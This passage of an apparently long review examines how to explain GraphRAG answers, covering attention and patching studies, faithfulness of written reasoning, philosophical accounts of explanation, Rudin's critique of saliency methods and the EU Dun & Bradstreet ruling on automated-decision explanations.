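In Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, about 10 attention heads were enough when the model answered from the context, but more than 30 were necessary when it answered from memory. The two sets had little overlap, and MLPs mattered consistently only for answers from memory. These results suggest that a researcher could tell whether a model took a country from t4 or from memory by checking which components the answer depends on. However, every context that the models followed contradicted their memory. A model may use different components when t4 and its memory agree, as they usually do in GraphRAG.

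Recording attention weights, which show how much each head draws on each token, takes less computation. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) computes them for every node and edge in the subgraph. However, a high weight does not prove that the model used the triple. Basu and colleagues found that when a model answered from memory, the heads that normally point to the source of an answer still attended strongly to the answer in the context.

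Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, looked at attention in a GraphRAG setting. (This is a different group from the one that built XGRAG.) Llama-2-7b answered 5,000 questions about films from subgraphs of up to 20 triples. They measured how much more attention the answer paid to triples on the shortest path between question and answer than to all other tokens. They also measured how closely the model's activations for the answer resembled its activations for the relevant triples, which they call semantic alignment. Splitting the answers at the median of each measure gives these rates of hallucination, meaning answers that did not match the correct one:

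| | High attention to the path | Low attention to the path |
|---|---|---|
| High semantic alignment | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Low semantic alignment | 10.9% | 22.2% |

They interpret high attention to the path as over-reliance on a shortcut. This is odd for one-step questions, where the shortest path is the triple that states the answer. High attention was also associated with more errors in one row and fewer in the other. The groups barely differed in attention. By the published formula, the four group averages correspond to 85 to 88 per cent of all attention falling on the path.

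The hallucination detector had an AUC of 0.66 on Llama-2 with the two internal measures alone, and 0.83 with added surface features such as answer length and comma count. So the internal measures carried some information, but much of the detector's success came from the surface features. The researchers did not alter the attention or the activations, so the study cannot show that either caused the errors.

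In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) intervened on models' activations. They used 7,642 examples to calculate the average difference between a model's activations when a false answer appeared in an irrelevant sentence and when it appeared in a relevant one. While the model answered new questions, they added or subtracted multiples of this difference at the false answer's position. Gemma2-2B normally copied a false answer from an authoritative-sounding context and almost never gave the true one. Adding 30 times the difference made it give the true answer to up to 66 per cent of the questions in one benchmark. Subtracting 3 times the difference made it copy the false answer from a vague context it normally ignored in up to 34 per cent of cases.

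Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. Copying did take a smaller push and could be induced in more places, but the success rate was lower. The effects were much weaker in OLMo-2-1B, at 25 and 15 per cent. Still, the experiment shows that whether a model uses context or memory can depend on something a researcher can find and change without changing the prompt.

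Other studies locate steps of the process in particular layers. He and colleagues found that copying a name in Qwen3-8B depended on two groups of its 36 layers, one just past the middle and one near the end. Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer model on prompts with five chains of two facts each. For about the first 400 training steps, it learned to guess among the entities at the ends of the chains. After about 800 steps, it abruptly switched to following the right chain, with the second layer finding the middle entity and the third using that entity to find the one at the end. Llama2-7B also began to answer correctly after further training on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, and it still did so when prompts had up to five chains. Guo and colleagues infer that it had switched to the same method, but their main evidence is its answers.

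### Patching is also perturbation

In patching, as in computing an importance score, the researcher changes something, runs the model again and compares the outputs. A deletion changes the prompt and allows all the later computation to change as a result, while a patch can change one step of the computation and hold others fixed.

Intervening inside the model doesn't by itself explain how the model used a fact. A researcher who patches each attention head in turn and lists the ten with the largest effects gets a ranking much like XGRAG's, but of heads instead of triples. Heimersheim and Nanda call this kind of search exploratory, as opposed to confirmatory experiments, which test a hypothesis about what the components do, usually by patching many at once.

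For the film, the hypothesis might be that a certain group of heads copies the country from t4 without reading the relation. If so, these heads should carry L when t4 names L, and they should still carry K when t4 describes K as D's favourite country. Patching all the other heads should leave the answer unchanged. If any of these predictions fails, the researcher has to revise the hypothesis. A ranking yields no comparable predictions about what the components do.

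Patching needs controls as well. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) credits an effect to a group of heads only if it is larger than the effect of patching the same heads with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains unrelated tokens, and larger than the effect of patching an equal number of randomly chosen heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also check whether disabling the heads damages other tasks, since a large effect might only mean that the model needs those heads for tasks in general.

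A researcher can also test a hypothesis about the process without looking inside the model, for example by adding a distracting chain to the prompt or by using two names for one country. Many commercial models can only be studied with tests like these, because their providers do not give outsiders access to the activations.

### The model's written reasoning

Asking the model how it used a triple would be much simpler, and many models already write out their reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues, who built XGRAG, object that such reasoning is often heuristic and lacks causal grounding.

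In the film example, the direct-first model could write, "D was born in C, and C lies in K, so the answer is K." Every statement in this explanation is true and appears in the prompt, but the explanation describes what the chain-first model did.

Steps that the model writes before its answer become part of its input, so they can affect the answer. A researcher can test this by changing "C lies in K" to "C lies in L" in the written reasoning and letting the model continue. If it now answers "L", the answer depended on that step. The test doesn't show how the model came to write the step, since it might have chosen K first and then written steps that led to it. Deleting the step would be less informative, because removing almost any step lowered the models' scores in Basu and Chakraborty's experiments.

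Writing out the steps may also change how a model reaches its answer. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) used a form of patching to compare models trained with and without written steps. On comparison and sorting tasks, the models trained without them depended on particular tokens in the first seven layers, while those trained with them showed no clear pattern. On a task that required combining two facts, as the film question does, the model trained with written steps showed a clear step-by-step pattern, and the model trained without them could not do the task. Asking a model to write out its reasoning may therefore explain a different process from the one that produces a direct answer.

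Some developers train models to write out paths through a graph. *KG-TRACES* (2025) reports that such a model gave a correct first answer to 87.1 per cent of the questions in the WebQSP benchmark when its prompt included graph paths. Without the training to write out its reasoning, the figure was 83.9 per cent. The training evidently improved accuracy, but that doesn't show that the written paths were faithful. The model also answered 76.6 per cent of the questions correctly with no graph paths in its prompt, so it may often have been able to write a plausible path to an answer it could give without them.

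### Systems that run a formal query

In another kind of system, the language model translates the question into a formal query, in a language such as SPARQL, and a database program runs the query on the graph. The model itself doesn't read the triples. For the film question, the query might be, in plain words, "find the director of F and return that person's country of birth". The program matches t1 and t4, and can list them. A query for the country that contains the director's birthplace would match t1, t2 and t3 instead. The query shows which route the system took, which no removal score could show for the two film models.

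Removal scores are also easier to interpret here. If the query is for the country of birth, deleting t1 or t4 produces an empty result, and deleting t2 or t3 has no effect. The triples that score 1 are exactly the ones the program used, because the query has no other way to reach the answer. This makes the system brittle, since it returns nothing when t4 is missing, even though the other three triples imply the answer.

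The list of triples does not explain why the model wrote that query. Suppose the model had written a query for the director's citizenship instead of the country of birth. The program would run it correctly and might return the wrong country, with a complete and accurate list of the triples used. To explain the mistake, a researcher would need to find out what in the question, the model's instructions or its training led the model to use citizenship. She could reword the question or remove some of the relations available to the model, but this would again perturb a language model's input, and the result would be difficult to interpret for the same reasons.

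## What counts as an explanation

Researchers can learn more about how a model used a fact by testing its insides than by deleting triples. It doesn't follow that deletion explains nothing, because that depends on what an explanation has to contain. The case against importance scores can be put as an argument with two premises:

1. An explanation of an answer must say how the facts in the prompt produced it.
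2. Importance scores do not say how the facts produced it.
3. Therefore, importance scores are not explanations of answers.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The second premise has good support, since two models can reach an answer in different ways and still have identical scores. Philosophers disagree about the first, though it looks obvious, and people often accept explanations that don't meet its requirement. For example, people accept "The crops failed because it didn't rain" as an explanation even though it leaves out how plants use water.

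A case where the measurement is sound is a good test of the first premise. Suppose the prompt for the film question contains three triples, F is too obscure for the model to remember, and the researcher has run all the controls. The model answers "K". Without t1 or t4, it replies that it can't tell.

| Label | Triple | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | (F, directed by, D) | 1 |
| t4 | (D, country of birth, K) | 1 |
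| t6 | (F, running time, 94 minutes) | 0 |

Together, these scores reveal a little about the process. They rule out a model that repeats any country in the prompt, because it would still answer "K" without t1, and t1 would score 0. But a model that checked only whether the prompt named a director, and then repeated the country, would produce exactly this table.

### What would have made a difference

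The philosopher James Woodward gives the best-known interventionist account of explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this account, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. An explanation shows how the outcome would have been different under such interventions. Woodward doesn't require knowledge of the steps in between. Someone who discovers that a dial controls an oven's temperature can explain why the oven is hot by citing the dial's setting, without knowing how the oven is wired.

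An interventionist would therefore reject the first premise if "how" refers to the steps inside the model. On this view, the two scores of 1 would explain the answer because they identify facts that made a difference to it.

Under Woodward's definition, however, an intervention must affect the outcome only through the thing it targets. Deleting the hypertension node from the path in the medical exam question also left gaps in the text and may have changed the article search, so it may well fail this condition. Philosophers call an intervention that fails it "fat-handed". For an interventionist, the controls for damaged text and changes in retrieval therefore help determine whether a score explains anything.

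An interventionist would also ask for more than the table contains. Woodward expects an explanation to answer a range of "what if things had been different?" questions, but a removal score answers only what would have happened without the triple. Even that answer is incomplete, because a score of 1 doesn't show what the model said instead. A better explanation would be a rule such as "the model gives the country of birth that the prompt states for the person it names as director", which a researcher can test by changing the names and adding other directors. For Woodward, a rule explains more if it stays true under a wider range of changes, and "the model answers K when t4 is present" stays true under very few.

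t4 scores 0 when t2 and t3 are also in the prompt, but an interventionist wouldn't conclude that t4 was causally irrelevant. Woodward, like Halpern and Pearl, lets the researcher run the test under changed circumstances, for instance after removing t2 from the prompt.

### Parts, activities and organisation

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, defends a mechanistic account of explanation in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). On this account, explaining how something behaves requires describing its parts, what they do, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. One of his examples is a set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. The equations predicted the electrical signal in a nerve cell very accurately, but nobody yet knew about the channels in the cell's membrane that let charged particles through. Craver argues that the equations alone described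 the signal without explaining it.

A mechanist would accept the first premise. The triples are the model's input, not parts of the model, so the score table only describes the behaviour that needs explaining. That description is also much less detailed than the one Hodgkin and Huxley had.

The mechanist would still want to know which components find the name D, which ones carry K to the end of the prompt, and in what order. Craver also gives a test for whether a component belongs to the mechanism. Changing the component should change the behaviour of the whole, and vice versa. Activation patching can test the first condition, for instance by checking whether overwriting the output of one attention head stops the model from answering "K". To test the second, a researcher could ask about the film's running time instead and check whether the same head stops carrying K.

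Craver warns against "filler terms", words such as "process" or "encode" that stand in for an undescribed part of a mechanism. "Synthesizes" seems to be a filler term in the claim that a model synthesizes information from a graph.

GraphRAG's retriever and the program that writes triples as text are easy to describe because they are often ordinary software. Their logs can show that the search went from F to D and then to K, so a mechanist could explain how t4 got into the prompt, but not what the model did with it.

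One objection to this account is that a full description of a language model's mechanism would list billions of multiplications, which nobody could follow. Craver would reply that an explanation needs only the relevant parts. But researchers have to intervene on the model and see what changes to find those parts, so even a mechanist can use perturbation as a step towards an explanation.

### Why this answer and not that one

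According to a third account, a "why" question usually contains an implicit comparison. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that people who ask "why P?" often mean "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates this with the example of Elmo, who drank some water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. A better answer to the second question would be that he hates tea.

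Lipton holds that explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, surveyed the social-science research in 2019 and concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive in this way. He also found that people select a few causes from the many available and adapt their explanations to the listener.

In the score table, the model declines to answer when t4 is missing. The score of 1 therefore helps explain why the model named K rather than no country. A user is more likely to ask why it said K rather than L, where she thought the director was born. Invented probabilities for a model that partly remembers D show that these two questions can have different answers.

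| Answer | Probability with the full prompt | Probability without t4 |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| L | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| No country | 0.05 | 0.68 |

To measure the effect of a triple $t$ on the preference for P over Q, one can compare the odds before and after removing it from the subgraph $S$:

$$\Delta_{P,Q}(t) = \log\frac{p(P \mid S)}{p(Q \mid S)} - \log\frac{p(P \mid S \setminus \{t\})}{p(Q \mid S \setminus \{t\})}.$$

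For t4, this is 3.71 when the foil is "no country" and 0.18 when it is L. The model preferred K to L by 15 to 1 even without t4, so t4 explains very little of that preference.

The published methods don't specify the foil, which can change from one element to the next. In the invented XGRAG example, removing t2 produced "The director's birthplace is not given" and removing t3 produced "The director of F was born in C". XGRAG would rank the two triples on one scale, although their scores compare the original answer with different alternatives. KGRAG-Ex counts a switch from "an association" to "a sequence" the same as a switch to "a dysplasia", but only the first kind is relevant to why the model didn't answer "a sequence".

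Jacovi and Goldberg argue that methods like LIME also have a foil, made up of all the altered inputs, many of which may not be natural language. KG-SMILE's coefficients likewise compare the answer with a mixture of answers from graphs with random triples missing. A user who asks why the model gave its answer is unlikely to have that mixture in mind.

A contrastivist could accept a removal score as an explanation, even without an account of the mechanism, if the score used the foil the user cared about. The system therefore has to prompt the user for her foil or at least show which one it used.

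### Two senses of "how"

The argument against the scores uses "how" in both premises, and the word is ambiguous. It can refer to the way the answer depends on the facts or to the steps by which the model computed it.

If it means the steps, the second premise is true, because removal scores don't reveal them. But only a mechanist has to accept the first premise, so the argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that difference-makers can explain.

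If "how" means dependence, interventionists and contrastivists can accept the first premise too. The second premise then becomes doubtful, since removal runs show something about how the answer depends on the facts. The second premise is still largely true of the scores alone. An importance score of 0.4 doesn't indicate what the model answered after the deletion, so it leaves out both the foil and the direction of the change.

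The argument is therefore stronger against the scores than against the runs that produced them. Without further runs, a system could list each deletion with the answer that followed, which would give an interventionist or a contrastivist part of what they want but would satisfy a mechanist no more than the scores do.

### What people take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg consider the problem from the reader's point of view. They studied systems that classify a text and highlight some of its words as an explanation. In the usual design, a selector picks the words and a predictor chooses the class from those words alone. Researchers had called such highlights faithful because they were provably the predictor's only input.

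Jacovi and Goldberg show that this guarantee isn't enough. The selector could classify the text itself and pass on the class through its choice of words, for instance by highlighting the start of a review when it is positive and the end when it is negative. Such a highlight, which they call a Trojan explanation, would be faithful in the accepted sense but useless to a reader, who would assume that the highlighted words mattered.

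Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether this could happen in practice by training a separate classifier to guess the systems' decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. On long film reviews, where chance is 50 per cent, it scored 54 per cent for one system and 69 per cent for another. On news articles with four topics, where chance is 25 per cent, it scored between 35 and 42 per cent for three systems. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictors relied on position, but nothing in the design prevented it.

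In another of their examples, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is only "disappointed" that it is so short. The selector classes the review as negative because of the word "Iran", but highlights "disappointed", and the predictor reaches the same conclusion from that word. This looks like an innocent mistake to the reader, who never learns about the prejudice behind it.

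Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explaining a decision has two parts. Causal attribution identifies what caused the decision. Social attribution is the intention that people read into the process when they see the explanation. They call an interpretation faithful if it gives accurate causal information, and aligned if the model also behaves as people assume when they see the interpretation. They note that readers may assume different things about a highlight, depending on whether they take it as a summary of the text or as evidence for a decision.

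| Assumption about the highlighted text | Summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the decision | | yes |
| The system chose it after making the decision | | yes |
| It is enough for making the decision | yes | yes |
| The system chose it without regard to the decision | yes | |
| The system chose it before making the decision | yes | |
| It includes everything that informed the decision | yes | |

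Users may make the same six assumptions about a graph with its important triples coloured in. Removal scores guarantee only one of them, that the system chose the triples after answering. With all four film triples in the prompt, only t1 has a nonzero score, but t1 alone isn't enough to produce "K", and the answer depended on more than t1. A user would therefore be wrong to take the coloured triple as a summary or as evidence.

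Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy is a different order of operations, called predict-select-verify. The model first answers from the full text, then a selector chooses a highlight, and finally the model must give the same answer from the highlight alone. A graph method could add this last step with one more run of the model. The set {t1} would fail this test, and {t1, t4} would pass.

The set {t1, t2, t3} would also pass this check for a model that had taken the country from t4, so passing does not show which triples the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this, since they say that the highlighted text did not cause the decision and need not include all the evidence. The check also depends on how the model interprets the text. A model that misinterprets (F, premiered in, N) as a fact about the director's origins could answer "N" from that triple alone. The triple would then count as evidence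 in their sense without supporting the answer.

They add a contrastive version that handles this case rather well. The user names a foil and picks a highlight that she thinks supports it. If the model gives the foil from that highlight, the program looks for the smallest addition that restores the original answer. In one of their examples, a model had classified a business story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. It chose the right topic when the headline was removed, but adding back any one of three words or fragments from the headline ("Siemens", "Cell" or "Users") restored the mistake. For the film, the user would name K and pick t1 and t4. If the model then answered "K", and adding the triple about the premiere changed the answer back to "N", she would have found the triple that overrode the right facts.

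Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging explanations by how convincing they are, which researchers often do by comparing an explanation's highlights with ones that people have marked. The accuracy test for KG-SMILE makes this kind of comparison. Jacovi and Goldberg regard the pursuit of convincing explanations as an ethical problem because someone trying to find out why a model was wrong doesn't want the system to persuade her that it was right.

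### Evidence and its interpretation

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, build on this work by splitting an explanation into two components. The first is evidence, which for them means any objective information taken from the model, such as its attention weights. (This differs from evidence for an answer.) The second is an interpretation, a hypothesis about what the information means. For a model $M$ with input $x$ and output $\hat{y}$,

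$$e = \xi(x, \hat{y}, M), \qquad E = g(e, x, \hat{y}, M).$$

A method $\xi$ extracts evidence $e$, and an interpretation $g$ turns that evidence into an explanation $E$, which must answer a user's "why" question. Rizzo and colleagues treat faithfulness as a property of the interpretation, because the evidence has no meaning by itself.

Attention weights show why Rizzo and colleagues separate numbers from their interpretation. The weights accurately record a step in the computation, but many researchers interpreted each weight as the importance of a word to the output. Rizzo and colleagues conclude from later studies that this interpretation is false. In a linear regression, by contrast, the coefficients describe the whole model, and Rizzo and colleagues regard the usual interpretation as faithful once the inputs are on the same scale.

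For t4's removal score, the evidence is a pair of runs, one with the triple and one without. At least three interpretations are possible.

| Interpretation | A test |
|---|---|
| The answer changes when t4 is missing. | Repeat the deletion. |
| The model took the country from t4. | Change K to L in t4. |
| The model found D in t1 and then looked for D's country of birth. | Add a second director who was born elsewhere. |

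A message that calls t4 "important" doesn't specify any of these. The first nearly restates the score, and a reader may well assume the third. Rizzo and colleagues want an interpretation to be testable, with clearly defined variables. By this standard, most of the disagreement over importance scores is about interpretations that nobody has written down.

Their framework also casts doubt on the argument's conclusion. A score by itself would not be an explanation, but only because no number is an explanation until someone interprets it. Under the first interpretation, the score becomes a limited explanation of why the answer changed in this run.

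They go on to suggest how one might calculate the faithfulness of a whole explanation:

$$\Phi = \sum_i \epsilon_i\,\phi_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is how accurately the interpretation describes step $i$ of the model's computation, and $\epsilon_i$, the explanatory potential, is how much of that step the evidence covers. The proposed way of measuring this potential is less convincing for perturbation methods. For SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, the proposal would measure it as the share of possible nearby inputs that the researcher has run. Four film triples have 16 possible subsets. Running the original input and removing each triple once covers five of them, for a potential of about 0.31, and running all 16 would raise it to 1. But the chain-first and direct-first models give the same answers to all 16, so the potential would be 1 even though the evidence couldn't distinguish between two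 different sequences of steps. Counting inputs therefore doesn't measure how much the evidence reveals about each step, which the formula requires.

### Where a model looks

The best-known criticism of this type of explanation is in Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She objects, for example, that saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that a classifier relied on, do not tell the user what the classifier does with those parts. She prints two maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so if one explained why the picture shows a husky, the other would explain equally well why it shows a flute.

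Rudin's example suggests a check for graph methods. When a model has answered "K", a researcher can score each triple by its effect on the probability of "K", then by its effect on the probability of a wrong answer, such as "N". If the same triples rank highest for both answers, the ranking doesn't explain why the model preferred "K". Rudin complains that demonstrations usually show saliency maps only for the correct label, which hides this problem.

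A second objection is about the word "explanation". Many methods fit a simple model to the outputs of a complicated one, and the simple model can match those outputs using different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its predictions. Their model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. She would call the output of such methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

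This second objection is weaker against removal scores. ProPublica had to work from records in which race, age and criminal history varied together, but a researcher can delete t4 and keep the other triples the same. KGRAG-Ex and XGRAG also don't fit a second model. KG-SMILE does fit one, a regression that could misrepresent the system it approximates.

The point about saliency maps applies fully to removal scores, which identify a fact without describing what the model did with it. Leaving something out doesn't make an explanation false. "She missed the flight because of the traffic" leaves out nearly everything and may be all that her host needs to know. Removal scores can be defended in the same way as long as the user understands what is missing. That defence is weaker when the interface labels the coloured triples a reasoning trace.

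Rudin recommends using models that people can understand directly, at least for decisions with serious consequences. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes her proposed rule that nobody could use a black box for such a decision without proving that no interpretable model was equally accurate. No interpretable model can write free text as a large language model does. But for questions like the one about the film, a formal query on the graph comes quite close to what she wants, because the query shows which relations the database followed.

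### Repairing a graph and contesting a decision

Another way to resolve the dispute is to ask what the explanation is for. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting and never showed them to users. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish three purposes: helping a developer debug the model, helping somebody affected by a decision dispute it, and helping a user who doesn't know the right answer decide whether to trust the one she got.

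On this view, a removal score can be a sufficient explanation for a developer who maintains a graph. Suppose the film system answers "N", and removing the triple about the premiere changes the answer to "K". The developer then knows which triple to check, and she can rewrite it and rerun the question to see whether the repair worked. She doesn't need an account of the model's attention heads to do this.

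The score can also help her decide what kind of repair to make, if she judges the triple's content herself. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a model can focus on the wrong part of its input or draw the wrong conclusion from the right part, and that the two errors need different remedies. A high score for an irrelevant triple suggests that the model focused on the wrong part, while a high score for a true and relevant triple suggests that it drew the wrong conclusion.

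This has limits, even for developers. If the model treats any country linked to a film as the director's birthplace, rewriting one triple will fix one question, but the model will make the same mistake on the next film that has a triple about its shooting location. To prevent that, the developer needs a rule that describes the model's behaviour over many prompts, though she may still not need to know the mechanism.

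People who contest a decision usually need more than an importance score. Suppose a lender's system retrieves triples about an applicant and refuses her a loan, and the triple with her address has the highest score. The model may have confused her with a previous tenant who had debts, in which case she should correct the record. Or it may have treated the whole neighbourhood as a bad risk, in which case the record is right and she should object to being judged by where she lives. The score is compatible with both, so she can't choose her objection until she knows how the model used the address.

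The purpose of an explanation only determines which question it has to answer, and the answer must still be true. A company that wants fewer complaints therefore can't meet this standard with a comforting but false story. The purpose that counts should also be that of the person asking, which is Jacovi and Goldberg's reason for not aiming at persuasion.

### What European law requires

EU law has had to settle a version of this question because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading interpretation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

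A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also disclosed a score that suggested her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

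The Court held that this right exists mainly so that people can express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. She was therefore entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency also had to explain how the real result came about and why it differed from the one it had given her.

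But the Court didn't ask for a full account of the mechanism. It said that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be concise and intelligible enough. A printout of a language model's activations would presumably fail for the same reason.

The language versions of the judgment differ on whether the person must learn how the system used her data. Under the provisional English text, she must be able to understand which of her data went into the decision. German was the language of the case, and an English translation of the German text by the legal site datenrecht.ch adds "in what way". The Court's English press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also includes "and how they have been used". Under the fuller wording, a ranking of data by influence would cover which data were used but not how.

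The judgment comes close to endorsing an interventionist explanation. It says that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the woman how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The English press release is more cautious, saying this "could in particular be appropriate", while the German one from the Court of Justice of the European Union says it could be enough to meet the requirements of transparency and comprehensibility.

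This passage seems to address only whether counterfactual information is clear enough, although it could be read as saying that such information is all the law requires. The Court's formal answer still requires the procedure and principles, and it doesn't mention variations. The Court also left the decision to the Vienna court and spoke only of profiling like that in the case.

Even on the generous reading, an importance score would not be the information the Court described. From "If you had lived at your address for two more years, the operator would have accepted you", the applicant can learn what would have had to be different and by how much, but she can learn neither from "Length of residence: importance 0.8". Deleting her length of residence would show what happens when that field is empty, and hers is not. A lender that used GraphRAG would get closer to the Court's example by changing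 the value in a triple and reporting the new decision, as in the replacement test for t4.

The right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects, so it wouldn't apply to the film question or the medical exam. Metikoš (2025) notes in *A Procedural Sedative* that an earlier judgment extended the right to some preparatory decisions, such as a credit score that someone else relies on.

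Metikoš criticizes the 2025 judgment. He argues that companies choose which explanation to give and have an interest in avoiding blame, while people no longer get the technical information they would need to check it. He concludes that the law provides a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. This goes a little too far, since the Court required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", which an invented procedure would not satisfy. His point about checking is stronger. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must allow the woman to determine if the decision was really based on it. The Court of Justice replied that another part of the same article lets her check whether her personal data are correct, which is a different question.

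Counterfactual information can be abused in this way too. A lender could report only the change that makes its decision look reasonable, and omit that a different postcode would also have reversed it. But anyone with access to the system can easily test claims about what it would have decided. A court or data protection authority could change the postcode and run the application through the system again.
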